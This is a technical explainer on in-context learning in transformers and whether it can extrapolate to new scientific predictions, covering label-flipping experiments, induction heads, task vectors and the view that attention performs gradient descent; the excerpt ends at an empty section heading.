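# Can in-context learning in transformers generalise to out-of-distribution scientific prediction?

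## Background: learning from examples in a prompt

In in-context learning, a trained language model adapts to a task using examples in its input, with no change to the model itself. A user writes several solved cases followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text with an answer. OpenAI brought the method to wide attention in 2020 with its language model GPT-3, demonstrated mostly on language tasks such as translation and question answering. Researchers have since tried it on numerical and scientific prediction, such as estimating a new molecule's solubility from a list of molecules with measured solubilities.

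### Language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller probabilities to "your" and "that". To generate text, a program picks one of the candidates, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each, while rare words and long numbers split into several, so a model produces an answer such as 23.718 in pieces.

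A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. In pretraining, developers run the network over a huge body of text. At each token, they compare its prediction with the token that actually came next and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. They usually add further stages, such as training on instructions paired with good responses. The word "pretraining" often covers these stages too, because they also finish before a user's prompt arrives. The weights stay fixed from then on.

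Nearly all of these networks are transformers, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text and revises these vectors layer by layer. In the attention step, each token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses a sentence about a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it" was too tired or, in another version, too wide. At the word "it", the network draws most heavily on "chicken" and "road", since "it" could refer to either.

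The arithmetic is short. From each position's vector the network computes three others, which engineers call the query, the key and the value (this "query" has nothing to do with the unsolved case in a prompt, which has the same name). To update a position, the network multiplies its query with the key of every position up to and including its own, which yields one score for each. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, √d_k, and converts them into positive weights that add up to one, by a function called softmax. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the values in those proportions. For all positions at once this reads

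Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

The network's own weights are the same for every text, but it computes new attention weights for each one. This lets it use every earlier input and output in the prompt at the position where an answer must appear.

### Examples in place of training

The following prompt is small enough to solve by hand.

```
Input: 1   Output: 5
Input: 2   Output: 8
Input: 4   Output: 14
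Input: 7   Output: 23
Input: 5   Output:
```

The four solved lines are the in-context examples, or shots, and the last line contains the query. Most readers will answer 17, using the rule "three times the input, plus two". A zero-shot prompt describes the task in words without examples, a one-shot prompt includes one example, and "few-shot" loosely means a prompt with several.

The examples do not determine that answer. The formula 3x + 2 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 7) also fits all four of them, but it gives −7 at 5. People choose 17 because they expect simple rules. Statisticians call an expectation held before seeing any data a prior. A reader's prior comes from school mathematics and everyday experience, and a language model's comes from its pretraining. A prediction from any set of examples depends partly on the prior.

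*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave in-context learning its name. OpenAI had tried the approach with GPT-2 in 2019, but the results were poor, including 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, scored 14.6% on the same test with only an instruction and 29.9% with examples. Its input could hold 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly 10 to 100 examples in most tasks. On WebQuestions, another question set, examples raised its score from 14.4% to 41.5%. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's pretraining text, and that the examples had let the model adjust.

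Brown and colleagues also invented tasks that the pretraining text was unlikely to contain. In one, the model had to recover a word from a string with a stray character between every two letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred, which they took as a sign of real learning from the prompt. When given examples of addition, GPT-3 got every two-digit problem right, 80% of three-digit ones, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Memory cannot explain the successes, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. But GPT-3 had not learned a complete rule for addition either, since such a rule would work as well on five digits as on two. Later models score far higher on these tasks.

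Brown and colleagues left open whether few-shot prompting teaches a model a new task or helps it recognise one from pretraining, and they described a spectrum between the two. Translation clearly lies near the pretraining end, and unscrambling words probably lies near the other. Where a scientific task falls on this spectrum matters because a task that is new to science cannot have been in the training text.

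Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that in-context learning follows predictably from ordinary pretraining. Training text comes from many different sources, and the opening of a document gives clues about its source. A network that uses those clues predicts the rest of the document better, so training rewards adaptation to context. Their analysis concerns sequences of the same kind as the training sequences, and it ties performance on any task to the collection of tasks in pretraining. It does not guarantee good performance on tasks outside that collection.

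In-context learning differs from two older ways of using examples. The first is to fit a statistical model. An analyst picks a form, say y = ax + b, computes a and b from the examples, and applies the formula to the query. Anyone can inspect what was learned by looking at a and b. The second is fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train a pretrained model on examples of one task, changing its weights. According to Brown and colleagues, this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Some fine-tuning methods adjust far fewer numbers than the full set of weights. The most widely adopted, according to Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and thin matrices of width 8, that means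 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

In-context learning changes none of them. The network is one fixed function that takes the examples and the query together and returns an answer:

answer = F(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, query).

Anything a model learns from the examples in a prompt exists only in the intermediate values it computes while processing that prompt. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this learning is lost when the conversation ends. There is no fitted formula to inspect, so it is hard to tell what relation, if any, the model learned from the data.

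### Measuring a numerical prediction

Regression predicts a number from one or more inputs, while classification predicts a category. Researchers judge a regression by how well its predictions match the true values on cases held back for testing. Three measures of this are common in the literature.

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predicted and true values. If the true values for four queries are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a model predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8, the errors are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the mean squared error is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Perfect predictions give a value of 0. Mean squared error is hard to compare across quantities because it is in squared units of the quantity being predicted.

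R², the coefficient of determination, removes the units. It compares the squared errors with those of a predictor that answers the average of the true values every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean).

The true values have a mean of 5 and lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 away from it, so the second sum is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, and R² = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always predicts 5 scores 0. Despite its name, R² in this general form is not a square, and it falls below zero whenever the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean. It has no lower limit. Negative values are common in hard tests because the mean is calculated from the test answers, which the predictor doesn't have.

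The correlation coefficient measures how closely predictions follow a straight-line relation with the true values. It runs from −1 to 1, and adding a constant to every prediction or multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change it. For the predictions above it is 16 / √(20 × 14) ≈ 0.96. Other predictions for the same true values show that the measures can disagree badly.

| Predictions for 2, 4, 6, 8 | Mean squared error | R² | Correlation |
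|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | undefined |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 20 | −3 | −1 |
| 12, 14, 16, 18 | 100 | −19 | 1 |

The last row puts the cases in the right order, but every value is off by 10. That would be good enough for a chemist deciding which of four compounds to make first, but not for an engineer who needs the value itself. Some studies report the squared correlation as R², and by that measure the last row scores a perfect 1.

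R² depends on the test cases as well as on the errors. If the true values were 4, 5, 5 and 6 and the model missed by the same amounts as before, the second sum would shrink to 2 and R² would drop from 0.9 to 0. Comparing R² values from different datasets is therefore a poor way to judge which model predicts better.

### Baselines

A score means little without a baseline, a simpler method given the same examples and queries. The hand-solved prompt above shows how the usual baselines behave.

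- Least squares picks the line (or, with several inputs, the weighted sum) with the smallest total squared error on the examples; here it finds 3x + 2 and answers 17.
- Ridge regression does the same but adds a penalty on large coefficients, which steadies it when data are few or noisy; with a penalty of strength 1 on the slope, it answers 16.8.
- Nearest neighbour copies the output of the most similar example, or averages the outputs of several; the input closest to 5 is 4, so it answers 14.
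- A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts the inputs into groups by yes-or-no questions and answers with the mean output of the group.
- Gaussian process regression assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, to a degree the analyst sets, and returns a weighted mix of the example outputs along with an estimate of its own uncertainty.

Nearest neighbour and the random forest only average outputs from the examples, so on this prompt neither can predict a value above 23 or below 5, but the fitted line can. The choice of baseline therefore matters most when the right answer lies outside the range of the example outputs. All five baselines run easily on an ordinary laptop, so a laboratory has little reason to use a language model when they predict equally well.

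### The appeal and the difficulty of scientific prediction

In much of science, each data point takes a lot of work to obtain. A chemist may have to synthesise a compound before anyone can measure it, and a project may have twenty measurements when fine-tuning would need thousands. Twenty examples fit easily in a prompt, and input limits have loosened since GPT-3 in 2020. Jurafsky and Martin put the input of modern models at hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. A general language model was also pretrained on a great deal of scientific text, unlike any of the five baselines. If it can combine that background with a handful of new measurements, it could be useful where data are scarcest.

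Scientific prediction is also a severe test of in-context learning, because scientists usually need predictions for cases unlike those they have measured, such as a family of molecules that nobody has made, a material at a temperature outside the tested range, or a candidate stronger than anything in the dataset. Published data add the problem of contamination, the presence of test data in a model's training text. A model that has seen a measured value in a paper can give the right answer without using the examples. Contamination has affected this line of work from the beginning. A software bug left some test material in GPT-3's training data, and Brown and colleagues found 132 of the puzzles from one language test there.

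Maleki and colleagues observe that experiments on in-context learning often lead to contradictory conclusions because the results are sensitive to settings. Part of the problem is that "out of distribution" can describe cases unlike the pretraining data or cases unlike the examples in the prompt, and an experiment may test only one of these.

The question is how well a model predicts a new case from a few measurements when the case, or the rule behind the measurements, is unlike what came before. Does its answer still follow from the measurements, and is it better than a simple statistical method's?

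## What the examples do inside a language model

Brown and colleagues left open whether a language model learns a new task from examples or uses them to recognise one from pretraining. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named these task learning and task recognition in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, and found that models do both.

### Recognising a task and learning one

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye". The two pairs show only that the user wants French, so the model must already know the French for "goodbye".

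Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) give a clear case of learning in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They used private messages that two of them had exchanged, which appeared in no pretraining text. The prompt paired each message with its writer, and the model had to name the writer of a new one. All but one of the models they tried did better than guessing.

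Many scientific prompts could be either. The one below lists alcohols with the logarithm of their solubility in water, rounded.

```
Butanol: 0.0
Pentanol: -0.6
Hexanol: -1.2
Heptanol: -1.8
Octanol:
```

The measured value for octanol is about −2.4. A model might recall that figure from a published table and use the examples only to work out which quantity the numbers represent. Or it might infer from the examples that each extra carbon atom lowers the value by 0.6 and continue the trend. Both methods give −2.4, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used, but recall wouldn't work for a compound that nobody has measured.

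Pan and colleagues' definition suggests a way to tell them apart. Under pure recognition, the answer depends on which inputs and which outputs appear in the prompt, but not on which output goes with which input:

p(answer | query, pairs) = p(answer | query, inputs, outputs).

If someone shuffled the four solubilities among the four alcohols, a model that relied on recall would still answer about −2.4, while a model that fitted the trend would give a wrong answer.

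### Experiments with wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained 16 examples, either with correct labels or with labels drawn at random, so that an admiring film review might be labelled "negative". Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

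Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Examples with only inputs or only labels did about as well as no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mostly show a model what kind of text to expect, what the possible answers are and how to format them. They wrote that, on a strict definition of learning, the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, and that the method might fail on any task whose rule was not already in the model.

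That would rule out much of the scientific use, but the averages hid exceptions. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by nearly 14 points.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the examples instead of randomising them. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. The original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%, but the versions with extra training on instructions stayed at chance or above. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, small models lost a lot of accuracy and large ones lost very little.

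In one of their tests, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 instead of text, and the label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum of them passed a threshold. With 16 examples of each class, the largest model in OpenAI's Codex family beat guessing by 19 percentage points, and no smaller one beat it by more than 9. The numbers had no meaning for the model to recall, so this test is better evidence of learning a numerical relation than any of the sentiment tests. But the model only had to choose between two labels that had already appeared in the prompt.

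Pan and colleagues separated the two roles by comparing ordinary prompts with two altered kinds, across 16 classification datasets and three model families. In one, the labels were random, so the model could only recognise the task. In the other, arbitrary symbols replaced the labels, with a new assignment for every prompt and no instructions, so the model had to learn the task from the examples. Scores with random labels barely changed with model size or the number of examples; the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points above chance with eight examples. Scores with arbitrary symbols started low and rose with both. At 16 examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the real labels.

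This explains much of Min and colleagues' result, since most of their models had 13 billion parameters or fewer. Kossen and colleagues added that Min and colleagues had measured only accuracy, which can stay the same while the probability a model gives the right answer falls. They recorded the probabilities that models from the LLaMA and Falcon families gave each answer, for every number of examples that fit in the prompt. When a model did better than chance with correct labels, replacing them with random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave the right answer.

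Kossen and colleagues also disputed the claim that large models can override what they learned in pretraining. In their tests, models followed flipped labels more often than chance, but with less certainty than they followed normal ones. Adding examples narrowed this gap only up to a point, and explicit instructions didn't close it. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured success. Wei and colleagues checked whether the most probable answer changed, whereas Kossen and colleagues checked whether the model became as sure of the new rule as of the old one.

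Kossen and colleagues also found that the order of the examples affects a model's predictions, whereas least squares fits the same line whatever the order of the data. When they switched from normal to flipped labels partway through a prompt, or the reverse, the models leaned towards whichever rule came last, even after equal numbers of examples of each.

In all of these label experiments, the model only has to learn new names for categories it can already distinguish, as when it learns to write "foo" for a favourable review. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that such learning might be an advanced form of recognition. Lampinen and colleagues draw a related distinction between functions that assign an arbitrary output to each category and functions that apply one relation to every input. A solubility trend is of the second kind, so renaming known categories is weak evidence that a model can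 find one.

### Newer models

The models in those experiments are long out of date, and later results are more mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) ran flipped-label tests on transformers and on state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention. All of them learned the flipped relation to some degree, and models with attention gained most from extra examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model adopted flipped labels for financial news, but needed substantially more examples to do so than to take on a persona.

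Small models still struggle to follow inverted labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models given examples with only inverted labels matched those labels in 51.6% of predictions on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is about chance. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this is uninformative because the rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the inverted one, which is impossible with only two labels.

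Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, found a different problem in a much more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave it sixty kinds of problem, each governed by a textbook law, with and without ten solved examples that followed the same law. With the examples, the share of answers that the model derived from the law fell by 6 to 20 percentage points in each of five fields, as it turned to fitting a pattern to the examples. Jang and colleagues equate derivation with task recognition and fitting with task learning. The examples therefore drew the model away from what it knew, whereas the worry in 2022 was that examples merely prompt a model to use its existing knowledge. The effect on accuracy varied by field.

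### Heads that copy

Researchers cannot tell how a model arrives at an answer from its behaviour alone, so they also study its internal calculations. Each layer of a transformer runs the attention step several times in parallel with different weights, and each parallel copy is called an attention head. GPT-J has 448 heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers. Researchers measure what a head contributes by ablation, which means replacing its output with something uninformative, such as its average over many prompts, and measuring how much worse the model does.

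An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A turns up again, the head makes B more probable as the next token. The process takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector a trace of the token before it, so B's vector now also records that A preceded it.
2. When A appears again, the induction head's query at that position matches the key at B, because of this trace, and B receives most of the attention weight.
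3. The head copies B's information to the current position, which raises the probability of B.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Anthropic, 2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as small ones. It noted that copying can work on text unlike the pretraining data, because the pattern comes from the prompt.

In the solubility prompt, an induction head could retrieve −0.6 if the last line repeated "Pentanol", but "Octanol" has no earlier occurrence to match. The colon before each number does recur, so copying could supply one of the four values already in the prompt, as nearest-neighbour prediction would, but not −2.4.

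### Summaries that move between prompts

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model can condense its examples into a single vector. In one of their prompts, "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the correct answer is "Yellow". They first ran the examples with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow partway through the network. Then they ran a prompt containing only "Corn →" and replaced the vector at its arrow with the saved one. The later layers had access to the query and the saved vector but not to the examples.

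Across 18 simple tasks and several open models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that models had with the examples in view. Without the examples or the vector, they managed 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues also showed a model examples of one task while inserting the vector of another. When the examples called for the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised 77% of the time. All the tasks had one-token answers.

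Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar summary to particular heads. Their procedure for a task such as giving the opposite of a word was as follows:

1. Run many prompts with correct examples and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Run prompts whose example outputs are shuffled, so that the pairs no longer show a rule.
3. During these shuffled runs, replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
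4. Add together the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects across tasks (ten heads in GPT-J). The sum is the function vector.
5. Add the function vector to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, in one of the middle layers.

On prompts with no examples, the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These scores cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of the examples' benefit the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences, raising GPT-J's rate of producing an antonym after the words 'The word "x", means' from 1.5% to 55.2%.

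The vector had little effect when Todd and colleagues added it in the last layers. They infer that it triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than performing the task itself. This is close to a mechanism for task recognition. In the solubility prompt, a function vector could carry the instruction to give a log solubility, and later layers would supply whatever the model had learned about octanol. These tests cannot show whether such a vector could also hold a slope the model had just estimated, because they used tasks such as translation and antonyms, whose answers a model has already learned.

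### Which heads matter

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention pattern on a repeated string of random tokens, and a function-vector score, based on Todd and colleagues' test. Then they ablated the highest-scoring heads and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples each.

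Removing function-vector heads did much more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads seemed to matter at first, but some of them also scored highly as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as ablating random heads. The earlier case for induction heads relied partly on small models and partly on a different measure, the improvement in next-word prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Induction heads do affect that measure in most of the larger models, but it doesn't track accuracy on tasks with examples.

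In training snapshots of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism of function-vector heads.

Task recognition and task learning may depend on different attention heads, which Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) identified in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. Recognition heads push the hidden state towards the region of possible labels, and learning heads then turn it towards the correct one. Ablations and altered inputs affected the two abilities largely independently. However, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that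 the abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

### Where one summary is not enough

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposed that a task vector behaves like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt. They derived this for simplified transformers trained on linear regression, and it implies a testable weakness. Suppose the blended example has input x̄ and output ȳ, each a list of numbers. One simple learning step from that example predicts

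answer = ȳ (x̄ · x)

for a query x. The quantity in brackets is a single number, so the answer to every query is a multiple of the same list ȳ. Mathematicians call such a mapping rank-one. Dong and colleagues devised one-to-one mapping tasks that no rank-one rule can solve, and task vectors failed on them in real language models too. Inserting several vectors instead of one improved results across a range of tasks.

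Blending the examples in the solubility prompt into one would lose the slope. With equal weights, the blend is an alcohol with 5.5 carbon atoms and a value of −0.9. A line through that point with a slope of −0.6 predicts −2.4 for octanol, which has eight carbons, but a line with a slope of −0.2 predicts −1.4. A model that used only this blend would have to get the slope from its pretraining, though real hidden states contain thousands of numbers and may store more.

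Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, worked out exactly how the examples change the output of each head. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so it splits into a part from the examples and a part from everything else:

u = w u′ + b.

Here u′ is what the head would output if the examples were hidden, w is the share of attention left for the rest of the prompt, and b is what the head draws from the examples. If the examples receive 60% of the attention, w is 0.4. A task vector or function vector adds the same vector for every query, but in this formula the examples also rescale u′, which depends on the query.

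Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over a set of prompts, then applied these averages, which they call a task operator, to new queries without examples. The table gives their accuracy figures, in per cent, for the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3. "Reverse" and "deduplicate" are tasks on sequences, so the answer depends on every part of the input.

| What the model receives | Translation | Upper case | Reverse | Deduplicate |
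|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight examples in the prompt | 68.8 | 100 | 67.2 | 76.6 |
| No examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task vector | 49.2 | 94.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Function vector | 36.7 | 98.4 | 21.1 | 57.0 |
| Task operator | 67.2 | 100 | 60.2 | 65.6 |

Fixed vectors did fairly well on the easy tasks and badly on reversal. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the operator's score on reversal fell from 39.1% to 8.6% when Xiong and colleagues did not apply it to the tokens of the query's content. In such tasks the examples affect how the model processes the query, as well as the last token before the answer. A numerical estimate probably resembles reversal more than translation, since its digits depend on the details of the input and usually take several tokens to write. Xiong and colleagues did not test regression, however.

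To predict −2.4 from 0.0, −0.6, −1.2 and −1.8, a model that has not memorised the value has to estimate the change per carbon atom by comparing the examples, then apply it once more. Attention can combine the four values, but its weights are positive and add up to one, so by itself it can only average them, and no average of these values is below −1.8. Later layers would have to do the extrapolation. Theorists have described this step as gradient descent or Bayesian inference within the network, and have studied it mainly in small transformers trained only on mathematical functions.

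## The function-class view of in-context learning

Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's pretraining data, so it is hard to prove that a test task is new. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on mathematical functions. They choose every task themselves, and for several kinds of function they know the best possible prediction.

### Learning a class of functions

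Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set out the framework that most of this research uses. It starts from a function class, such as all linear functions of 20 inputs, and two probability distributions, one over the functions in the class (D_F) and one over the inputs (D_X). A program draws a function f from D_F and k + 1 inputs from D_X, then computes the outputs for the first k. The prompt is

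P = (x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x_query).

A model M learns the class in context, up to an error ε, if

E[ ℓ(M(P), f(x_query)) ] ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is the error of a single prediction, usually the squared difference, and E is the average over prompts drawn from the two distributions.

This definition concerns only a model's predictions, not how it produces them. Least squares is therefore an in-context learner of linear functions, as *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) points out. The definition also depends on the choice of D_F and D_X. A model can satisfy it for inputs between −1 and 1 and fail for inputs between −10 and 10, so the statement "this transformer has learned linear functions" is incomplete without the distributions.

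Training follows the same recipe. At each step the program draws a batch of new functions and writes a prompt for each. The transformer predicts every output in the prompt from the pairs before it, and the training adjusts its weights to reduce

E[ (1/(k + 1)) × the sum, for i = 0 to k, of ℓ(M(Pᵢ), f(xᵢ₊₁)) ],

where Pᵢ contains the first i pairs and the next input. The function changes from prompt to prompt, so a fixed formula for any one function is useless, and the transformer does well only if it can work out the current function from the pairs. Machine-learning researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. It resembles next-word prediction, but these transformers never see text. They receive each input directly as a list of numbers and return a number, without having to read or write digits.

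Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on 32 million functions, in 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. For linear functions of 20 inputs, this took about seven hours on one graphics card. They began with functions of five inputs and gradually increased the number of inputs. Without this schedule, training on 50 inputs made almost no progress.

### How well small transformers learn

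The linear functions had the form f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀, with every weight and every input drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Garg and colleagues scaled the errors so that a model that always answers 0 would score 1. They trained separate transformers on three other classes, also with 20 inputs:

- sparse linear functions, in which only three of the 20 weights differ from zero;
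- decision trees with four levels of yes-or-no questions, each asking whether one input is positive;
- small neural networks with one hidden layer of 100 units.

Each transformer was tested on new functions from its own class and compared with standard methods that had only the examples in the prompt. In the table, Lasso is a form of least squares that pushes most weights to zero, and XGBoost is a widely used program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

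| Function class | Examples | Transformer's error | Best standard method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 0.02 | 0 (least squares) |
| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | 0 (least squares) |
| Sparse linear | 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 (Lasso) |
| Sparse linear | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees | 100 | 0.12 | 0.31 (XGBoost, given only the signs of the inputs) |
| Small neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network of the same shape, trained on the examples) |

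Least squares is exact from 20 examples onwards because the data contain no noise and 20 equations determine 20 weights. The transformer comes close without explicitly solving those equations. Like Lasso, it needs far fewer examples on sparse functions, which means it learned in training that most inputs don't matter.

The largest gap is on decision trees, where XGBoost scores 0.62 when it receives the raw inputs. The comparison is uneven because the transformer gets its advantage from a prior that exactly matches the test. The transformer was trained on millions of trees with four levels and a cut at zero, while XGBoost has to allow for trees of any shape.

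Garg and colleagues' transformer did much better than it could have by remembering its training functions and picking the one that best fits the prompt. They calculated that, in 20 dimensions, using the nearest of 32 million random weight vectors in place of a new one would give an error of about 0.22, but the transformer's error was below 0.001. They then trained a transformer on only 10,000 different functions. Picking the nearest of those would give an error of about 0.5, yet this transformer did almost as well as the one that had seen 32 million.

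They also kept the examples fixed and varied the query to trace the function the transformer had in effect fitted. This function was close to the true straight line for queries of ordinary size.

### Attention as an estimator

One proposal is that a network with fixed weights fits a line by carrying out the steps of a standard fitting method in its layers. The simplest candidate is gradient descent, which starts from a guess, measures how the error on the examples would change if the guess moved slightly, and moves the guess in the direction that lowers the error.

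Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and the model y = wx, with w = 0 to begin with. Half the total squared error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ [(1w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²].

The gradient, or rate of change, of L is

1 × (1w − 2) + 2 × (2w − 4),

which at w = 0 equals −2 − 8 = −10. A step of size 0.2 moves w against the gradient:

w = 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2.

The prediction for the query is 2 × 3 = 6, which is correct.

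The same calculation works without ever writing down w. Multiplying out the prediction gives

0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) × 3 = 0.2 × [2 × (1×3) + 4 × (2×3)] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6.

Each term in the square brackets is an example's output multiplied by the product of its input and the new input. Attention does the same arithmetic, with the example's input as the key, the new input as the query, and the example's output times 0.2 as the value.

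| Example | Key | Attention query | Score (key × query) | Value (0.2 × output) | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Sum | | | | | 6 |

The table leaves out the softmax step of ordinary attention. With softmax, scores of 3 and 6 become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. If the values were just the outputs in the prompt, 2 and 4, the layer would predict 3.9, and no scores could raise the prediction above 4. Without softmax, a simplification theorists call linear attention, the sum can go beyond the outputs in the prompt.

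Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved the general result in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). One layer of linear attention can perform exactly one gradient step on a linear regression problem, for any number of inputs. They average the squared error over the N examples, so the 0.2 above corresponds to η/N in their notation, where η is the learning rate.

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them, so they also trained a single layer on random linear functions with ten inputs and ten examples. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched those in the proof, and the layer's predictions were nearly identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size.

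Stacking layers gives more gradient steps. With a step size of 0.1, the example above takes w from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the prediction rises to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. Trained transformers with two or five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched these transformers with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, which speeds up convergence. Networks with softmax attention also agreed with gradient descent, though less closely.

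When inputs and outputs arrived as separate tokens, as they do in text, a two-layer network performed one step rather than two. Its first layer apparently only joined each input to its output, a kind of copying related to induction heads. For curved functions such as sine waves, the ordinary neural-network layers between attention layers can first convert the inputs into features that are linearly related to the outputs.

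A fixed step size can fail when the inputs change scale. The step of 0.2 gave the exact answer above because it equals 1/(1² + 2²). Examples (2, 4) and (4, 8) follow the same rule, but the same layer would give w = 0.2 × (8 + 32) = 8 and answer 24. Least squares avoids this problem by dividing the sum of xy by the sum of x², which gives w = 10/5 = 2 for the original examples and w = 40/20 = 2 for the doubled ones. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) observes that attention naturally computes products, which suits gradient descent, and that gradient descent performs the division indirectly by repeated multiplication and addition.

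### Which estimator?

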